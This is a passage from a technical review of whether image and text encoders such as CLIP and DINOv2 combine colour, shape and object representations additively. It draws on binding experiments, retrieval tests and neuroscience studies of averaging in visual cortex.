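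Their evidence is indirect. They required every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations. Activations have a lot in common, so this requirement tends to make entries overlap, and the autoencoder's entries may overlap more than the features of DINOv2 do. A factorial test of the proposal's predictions would be more direct.

If colour and shape have separate mixtures, there should be no interaction between them. The token for a red cube is then the sum of the colour mixture's vector for red and the shape mixture's vector for cube. The vectors for different colours can lie anywhere among the colour landmarks, which functional ANOVA allows.

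Colour and shape interact when their landmarks share the weight in one mixture. Suppose the landmarks are "background" at (0, 0), "red" at (6, 0) and "cube" at (0, 6). Background always has a strength of 1, red has a strength of 1 if the object is red, and cube has a strength of 1 if it is a cube. Each landmark's weight is its strength divided by the total strength, so the weights sum to one.

| Picture | Weight of background | Weight of red | Weight of cube | Activation |
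|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey sphere | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| red sphere | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| grey cube | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | (0, 3) |
| red cube | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | (2, 2) |
| **Interaction contrast** | **1/3** | **−1/6** | **−1/6** | **(−1, −1)** |

Turning the sphere red moves the activation by (3, 0), but turning the cube red moves it by (2, −1). With the cube, the red landmark gains less weight, and some of that weight comes from the cube landmark. The additive share is still 0.96, so R² alone would barely show this competition between landmarks.

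More generally, if red has strength a and cube has strength c, the cube's presence reduces red's weight by a fraction c/(1 + a + c). The reduction is a third in the example but only about 8% if both strengths are 0.1, so weak features in a crowded mixture nearly add.

Weights that sum to one produce an interaction only when changing one property changes the total strength that the weights are divided by. If grey and sphere also have landmarks, each as strong as those for red and cube, and there is no background, every picture is half a colour landmark and half a shape landmark, and the contrast is zero. The proposal therefore predicts larger interactions for changes that make an object more conspicuous, such as grey to red or small to large, than for swaps between equally conspicuous values, such as red to blue. Ordinary addition with scattered interactions gives no reason to expect that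 difference.

The pattern of signs in the contrast, positive for what all pictures share and negative for each feature, is weaker evidence. Rescaling additive embeddings to length 1 produces the same pattern, and the normalisation steps inside a transformer can too. To tell the causes apart, a researcher could record the attention weights for one picture and reuse them while changing the object's colour and shape. If competition within mixtures causes the interaction, fixing the weights should largely remove it. If the interaction persists, it must come from elsewhere in the network.

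## Evidence on scenes with several objects

Suppose one picture shows a red cube and a blue ball, and another shows a blue cube and a red ball. If an encoder adds one vector for each colour and one for each shape, both pictures get the same embedding, red + cube + blue + ball. No later step that uses only the embedding can tell the pictures apart. An encoder that binds colours to shapes therefore cannot be exactly additive in colour and shape.

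Whole objects can still add. If every object has its own vector u and a scene is the sum of its objects, the embeddings of the two pictures differ by

u(red cube) + u(blue ball) − u(blue cube) − u(red ball).

This is the interaction contrast of colour and shape for single objects. When grey replaces blue and a sphere replaces the ball, it is (0, 0, 0) for encoder P and (0, 0, 2) for encoder Q. Q can bind colour to shape because of the same interaction that made it fail the test of addition on single objects.

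An additive encoder can partly avoid this argument if it has one vector for "red on the left" and another for "red on the right". If the cube is on the left in both pictures, only one of them has red on the left, so their embeddings differ even though the features add. But no single linear probe could then find red cubes on both sides. The embeddings of the red-cube picture and its mirror image have the same sum as those of the blue-cube picture and its mirror image, which rules out such a probe just as equal sums did for "red or cube, but not both". A linear probe that finds red cubes wherever they are is therefore evidence that colour and shape interact.

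*Is CLIP ideal?* argues that no embedding space like CLIP's can both recognise objects and bind attributes to them. In its proof, the ideal embedding of two objects is the sum of their separate embeddings, rescaled to length 1, and an attribute such as red shifts every object's embedding by nearly the same vector. A picture of a red cube and a blue ball therefore gets nearly the same embedding as one with the colours swapped. But the proof starts from inequalities, such as the requirement that a picture of a cube and a ball be closer to the caption "cube" than to "cone". It reaches an exact sum only by maximising similarity to the objects present minus similarity to all others. A small enough interaction between the objects' embeddings would still satisfy the inequalities and separate the swapped pictures.

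### Binding within pictures and within captions

The usual test of binding gives CLIP a picture and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped, so guessing would score 50%. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time on CLEVR's coloured solids and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE, a set of rendered scenes with two coloured animals.

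Koishigarina and colleagues then tested pictures and captions separately, training linear probes to name the colour of a particular object, such as the cube. The probes were 96% accurate on image embeddings and 100% accurate on text embeddings for CLEVR, and 95% and 100% accurate for PUG:SPARE. An embedding that only listed the colours present would let a probe choose between two and be right about half the time. That is a better baseline than the 12% the paper gives as chance for eight colours, and the probes far exceeded it. Position can't explain the result on PUG:SPARE, because its makers placed the attributes at random. In an older version of the dataset, each attribute always appeared on the same side.

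The control encoders were trained to recognise every attribute without linking attributes to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text. Both scores are lower than CLIP's but well above half, so even this training did not remove all the binding.

A visual search task gave similar results. The pictures contained many green balls and red cubes, and half of them also contained one red ball. The red ball's colour and shape both appear elsewhere in the scene, so only their combination is new. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings detected it more than 80% of the time in pictures of up to 35 objects, while matching the pictures to captions did no better than guessing.

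Some algebra shows how binding can be present in both kinds of embedding and still not help CLIP match them. Let g₁ and g₂ be the embeddings of the two pictures, and h₁ and h₂ those of their captions. The two correct matching scores minus the two swapped ones equal

g₁·h₁ + g₂·h₂ − g₁·h₂ − g₂·h₁ = (g₁ − g₂) · (h₁ − h₂).

If the representations of whole objects add, each bracket is an interaction contrast, one for pictures and one for captions. Both contrasts can be large, but if they are perpendicular, the correct captions score no higher overall than the swapped ones.

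Koishigarina and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by multiplying every caption's embedding by one fixed matrix. They trained the matrix on correct and swapped captions and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy on test scenes rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. On CLEVR, the cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and the text probes rose from 0.20 to 0.75. The gain in accuracy was smaller on SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs with subtly wrong captions, where accuracy on swaps rose from 62% to 74%. *Is CLIP ideal?* had predicted that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings could not solve the problem.

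These experiments do not show whether binding extends to new combinations. A probe for the cube's colour must be trained on cubes of every colour, so it could succeed even if the vector for each coloured cube were unrelated to the others.

### Scenes as sums of objects

In their 2026 study of binding, Uselis and colleagues tested whether the vectors for whole objects add. They estimated each object's vector by averaging the embeddings of all two-object scenes containing it. They predicted each scene's embedding from its two object vectors and measured R². For comparison, they predicted the embeddings from separate vectors for colours and animals. In the table, the number before each slash is the result when position is ignored, and the number after it is the result with a separate vector for each position in the scene.

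| Embeddings | R² from whole objects | R² from separate attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images (PUG:SPARE) | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| Untrained image encoder | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.34 |
| CLIP, captions | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Untrained text encoder | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.56 |

Random vectors scored about 0.01, so whole objects add fairly well in CLIP, and better than before training. For images, colour and animal as separate factors explain 71% of the variance and whole objects explain 84%, both allowing for position. The 13-point difference is specific to particular combinations of colour and animal, which binding depends on. The remaining 16% comes from interactions between the two objects and from details that vary within a cell. The part specific to colour-animal combinations was larger in the untrained encoder, at 19 points, so training did not create the interactions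 between colour and animal.

The PUG:SPARE figures may be too favourable, because the dataset seems to contain no scene in which the two animals share a colour or species, and such scenes are the hardest for addition. With 12 colours and 8 animals there are 96 possible objects, and each has 11 × 7 = 77 possible partners that differ from it in both colour and species. That makes 96 × 77 = 7,392 scenes, exactly the size of the dataset.

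DINOv2 matched or outperformed CLIP on all three image sets, with an R² of 0.78 to 0.86 on PUG:SPARE. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* ranked CLIP above DINOv2, with average cosine scores over 300,000 collages of 0.91 for SigLIP2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2. But the cosine score includes the shared baseline, which R² removes, so the two rankings need not conflict.

### Swapping one object for another

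If the vectors for whole objects add up to a scene's embedding, swapping one object's vector for another's should give the embedding of the edited scene. Uselis and colleagues checked their edits with probes and by searching the dataset for the scene with the closest embedding. The edits worked well when the scene's two objects had nothing in common, but often failed when the objects shared a colour or shape.

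| Embeddings | Objects identified, nothing shared | Objects identified, attribute shared | Right scene found, nothing shared | Right scene found, attribute shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CLEVR | 98% | 77% | 100% | 38% |
| DINOv2, CLEVR | 97% | 95% | 89% | 30% |
| CLIP, flat shapes | 98% | 68% | 99% | 14% |
| CLIP, captions | 99% | 86% | 99% | 73% |

The failure of the edit is evidence that the objects interact. Uselis and colleagues suggest that objects with a common attribute have overlapping vectors, which makes it hard to remove one without disturbing the other. But overlap alone can't explain the failure, because if objects added exactly, the edit would give the right embedding however much the vectors overlapped.

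The encoder may represent red only once, however many red objects there are. Removing a red cube from a scene that also contains a red ball would then remove the only copy of red. Partial edits, which subtract and add only a fraction of each vector, often worked better in these scenes, as this explanation predicts.

Accuracy dropped when the vectors came from single-object scenes, so an object's vector depends on whether the object appears alone. The drop was larger for DINOv2 on CLEVR (97% to 77%) and for captions (99% to 69%) than for CLIP's image embeddings. Finding the right scene was an easier test, and CLIP scored 97% on it on CLEVR. When the objects shared an attribute, only 25% of the CLIP edits on CLEVR passed the probe test.

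### What subtraction leaves behind

In another test, Uselis and colleagues subtracted either the attribute vectors or the object vectors from each scene and trained new linear probes on what remained.

| Image embeddings, PUG:SPARE | Attributes identified | Objects identified |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 94% | 96% |
| CLIP, attribute vectors removed | 5% | 85% |
| CLIP, object vectors removed | 2% | 1% |
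| Untrained, unchanged | 76% | 71% |
| Untrained, attribute vectors removed | 6% | 66% |
| Untrained, object vectors removed | 4% | 0% |

Once the main effect of red is removed, a probe can still identify a red cat, although no probe can identify red. What remains for red objects averages to zero over the animals, so no single direction stands for red. Each combination of colour and animal still has its own vector, which a probe can learn. The 85% result is therefore good evidence of an interaction between colour and animal.

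The near-zero scores are much less informative, because subtracting the averages nearly guarantees them, as it did for the linear probes of position in vision transformers. The untrained encoder shows the same pattern at lower accuracy. The test shows that object-specific vectors exist and that probes use them, but not that CLIP acquired them by learning to bind.

### Predicting objects the fit has not seen

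Uselis and colleagues tested whether an encoder stores an unrelated vector for every coloured shape or builds the vectors by a rule that also works for new combinations. They trained small neural networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its attributes, holding out some of the possible objects. They then used the networks to predict embeddings for scenes containing only held-out objects, and applied probes trained on real embeddings to the predictions.

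The predictions contained the right attributes more than 80% of the time once training covered more than 30% of the objects. But they contained the right objects at most 17% of the time for CLIP's image embeddings, 10% for DINOv2's and 21% for CLIP's captions. Two methods based on decision trees did no better. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the settings that scored highest on the test objects. They conclude that CLIP combines attributes differently for each object, which would make it hard for the image and text encoders to produce matching vectors for a new combination.

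They next trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, to see whether a better rule was possible. The scenes were lists of symbols describing objects with two or more attributes, and again every test object was new. With 400 possible objects, the encoders bound new objects accurately after training on about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% to 40% was enough. With 125,000, accuracy on new objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. The findings held when the inputs were pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, even with noise and overlapping squares.

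The comparison with CLIP is somewhat uneven. The CLEVR and PUG:SPARE scenes contain only 24 and 96 possible objects, so the networks trained to predict CLIP's embeddings had far fewer examples to learn from. The artificial training also included objects with swapped attributes as wrong answers, which directly rewards binding. CLIP's training rarely includes such wrong answers, and Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that this is why its two encoders were never required to bind in the same way.

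Uselis and colleagues compared three formulas that might describe how the successful encoders had learned to embed a scene. The first was a sum of attribute vectors. The second added a product for each object, multiplying its colour vector by its shape vector element by element. The third instead added a single product of all four attribute vectors in the scene.

Multiplying a colour value by a shape value for each object, then adding the products, can bind colours to shapes. For example, let red and cube each have the value 1, and let blue and ball each have the value −1. A scene with a red cube and a blue ball totals 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, while a scene with a blue cube and a red ball totals (−1) × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −2. Unlike a separate entry for every coloured shape, this rule extends to new combinations, because each colour and shape needs only its own value.

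The plain sum failed to identify new objects, and both products succeeded. The product of all four vectors fitted best. Since multiplication ignores order, this formula can bind only because the fit used different vectors for the scene's first and second objects. Across about 500 trained models, those that bound new objects well were also those the formula described well. The formula is not additive over whole objects, because the red cube's contribution depends on what else is in the scene. The encoders that bind best may therefore depart from addition between objects as well as within them. The same formula identified almost no new objects in CLIP or DINOv2.

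### Merging object vectors for search

If CLIP's text embeddings of whole objects added, a search engine could look for a picture containing both a "large red rubber sphere" and a "small blue metallic cube" by embedding each phrase separately and searching with the average of the two vectors. Averaging is equivalent to adding here because the search compares only directions. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried this on 1,000 rendered scenes with two or more objects in *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*. They measured Recall@10, the fraction of queries for which the right picture is among the top ten results.

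Recall@10 was 0.230 when searching with the full caption and 0.094 when searching with the merged vector. Two other ways of merging also did worse than the full caption. On photographs from the Visual Genome dataset, the drop was smaller, from 0.259 to 0.208. Merging worsened the match on at least one attribute for 998 of the 1,000 queries. When the match on colour improved, the match on shape got worse 81% of the time.

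This result is compatible with the R² of about 0.9 for captions, because Uselis and colleagues estimated their object vectors from captions with two objects, while Prakash and colleagues used phrases that each described one object. In the caption edits, vectors from single-object phrases were poor substitutes for vectors estimated from two-object captions. The search results are good evidence against adding vectors from separate phrases, but they provide little evidence on whether objects add in image embeddings, because the study merged only text vectors.

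Prakash and colleagues raised Recall@10 to 0.682 by matching the query's objects to each picture's objects one by one. For this step they described the pictures with the dataset's annotations, so the improvement doesn't show that the image embeddings contain the missing information.

### Sum or average

If every scene has two objects, neither an R² nor a successful edit can distinguish a sum from an average. Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo (2005), in *Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, studied the same question in a brain area whose neurons respond to particular objects. They showed monkeys shapes such as a star, a cross and a triangle for a tenth of a second, alone, in pairs and in threes. A typical neuron's response to several objects was close to the average of its responses to each one alone. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, this rule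 explained about 63% of the variance in individual neurons' responses.

Zoccolan and colleagues thought the likely cause was divisive normalisation, in which the activity of a group of neurons scales down each member's response. In a simple version,

response = (E₁ + E₂ + …) / (σ + N₁ + N₂ + …),

where E is how strongly each object drives the neuron, N is how strongly it drives the whole group, and σ is a constant. When σ is large, the responses to separate objects nearly add. When it is close to zero and the objects drive the group equally, the response to several objects is the average of the separate responses.

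Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, repeated the test on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to label photographs. They plotted each unit's response to several objects together against the sum of its responses to the same objects alone. The slope should be 1 if the responses add, 1/2 if they average over two objects, and 1/3 if they average over three. The table compares the measured slopes with those expected under four rules, assuming each object alone produces the same response. The baseline and division rules each have one constant, set here to match the measured slope for two objects.

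| Rule | Slope, two objects | Slope, three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Sum plus a fixed baseline | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Division, with σ half of N | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| VGG-16, measured | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The division formula predicts the three-object slope well, but VGG-16 has no step that performs such a division, so the formula describes the network's overall behaviour without explaining how the network produces it.

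An untrained copy of VGG-16 matched the average rule perfectly because it responded almost identically to every picture. If every response is r, the response to a pair of objects is r and the sum of the separate responses is 2r, so the slope is 1/2. The same network would also pass the test for addition, because r − r − r + r = 0. A slope near 1/2 is evidence of averaging only if the units respond differently to different objects and the researcher first subtracts the response to a blank picture.

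A newer study, *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain* (Mocz, Jeong and colleagues, 2023), found large differences between units that are not visible in the overall slope. It compared five convolutional networks with scans of a human brain area similar to the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. The average slope matched the brain's in about half of the network layers. But only 5% to 35% of the units in a layer had a slope between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with about 75% of voxels, the small volumes that a brain scan measures. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because each voxel pools the activity of a huge number of neurons, which evens out their differences.

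Mocz and colleagues also correlated each layer's whole pattern of activity for a pair of objects with the average of its patterns for the two individual objects. The correlations were above 0.8 but mostly below the brain's. Correlation ignores overall scale, so it can't distinguish averaging from summing. A perfect average or sum would give a correlation of 1, so many layers follow neither rule exactly.

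Neurons in the brain do not always average either. Bao and Tsao (2018, *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*) recorded from areas that specialise in faces or bodies. A neuron's response to a pair of objects could resemble its response to one of them alone or a weighted average of its responses to each, depending on the objects' categories, positions and contrast. They explain all these cases by normalisation among neighbouring neurons that prefer the same category.

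The question remains open for CLIP and DINOv2. Averaging could explain why edits with single-object vectors work less well, but edit accuracy is a weak test of it. An edit that is too strong still makes the new object the most prominent one in the scene, so a probe may identify it correctly anyway. Comparing the lengths of the shifts would be a more direct test.

### Position, occlusion and number of objects

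Position matters more in some datasets than in others. Giving each object a separate vector for each position raised CLIP's R² from 0.75 to 0.84 on PUG:SPARE, but only from 0.75 to 0.77 on flat shapes. Where the gain is large, the vectors that add represent a red cat in a particular position, for example, more than a red cat in general.

Adding a third object makes sums of object vectors less accurate. In CLEVR scenes with three objects, Uselis and colleagues found an R² of 0.72 from whole objects and 0.67 from separate attributes, so only 0.05 was specific to particular objects. The sum of the object vectors identified the right scene 76% of the time, compared with 94% for CLIP with two objects. When some objects partly hid others, this accuracy fell to 65%, although R² fell only to 0.70 and probes still identified the objects 91% of the time. Which parts of a partly hidden object are visible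 depends on the object in front of it, so some interaction is already present in the pixels.

Koishigarina and colleagues found that the accuracy of colour probes on image embeddings fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes. On text embeddings, it stayed above 80%. The decline is equally consistent with averaging and summing, because under either rule each of n similar objects contributes about 1/n of the variance between scenes, so any one of them becomes harder to read as n grows.

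Nearly all the evidence on addition comes from simple rendered scenes. Uselis and colleagues also used an image generator to make 625 realistic pictures of pairs of household objects with printed patterns, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. The sum of the object vectors identified the right picture 54% of the time, against 0.16% by chance. With four options, one of which had the patterns swapped, the sum identified the right one 81% of the time. Each scene had only one picture, so differences in size, lighting or the drawing of a pattern could account for many of the errors.

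The objects in these pictures are also unrelated and only stand near each other. Mocz and colleagues point out that averaging no longer holds in the brain when two objects are connected or form a familiar pair, such as a water jug and a cup. Image encoders may likewise be less additive for a person riding a horse than for a cube beside a ball.
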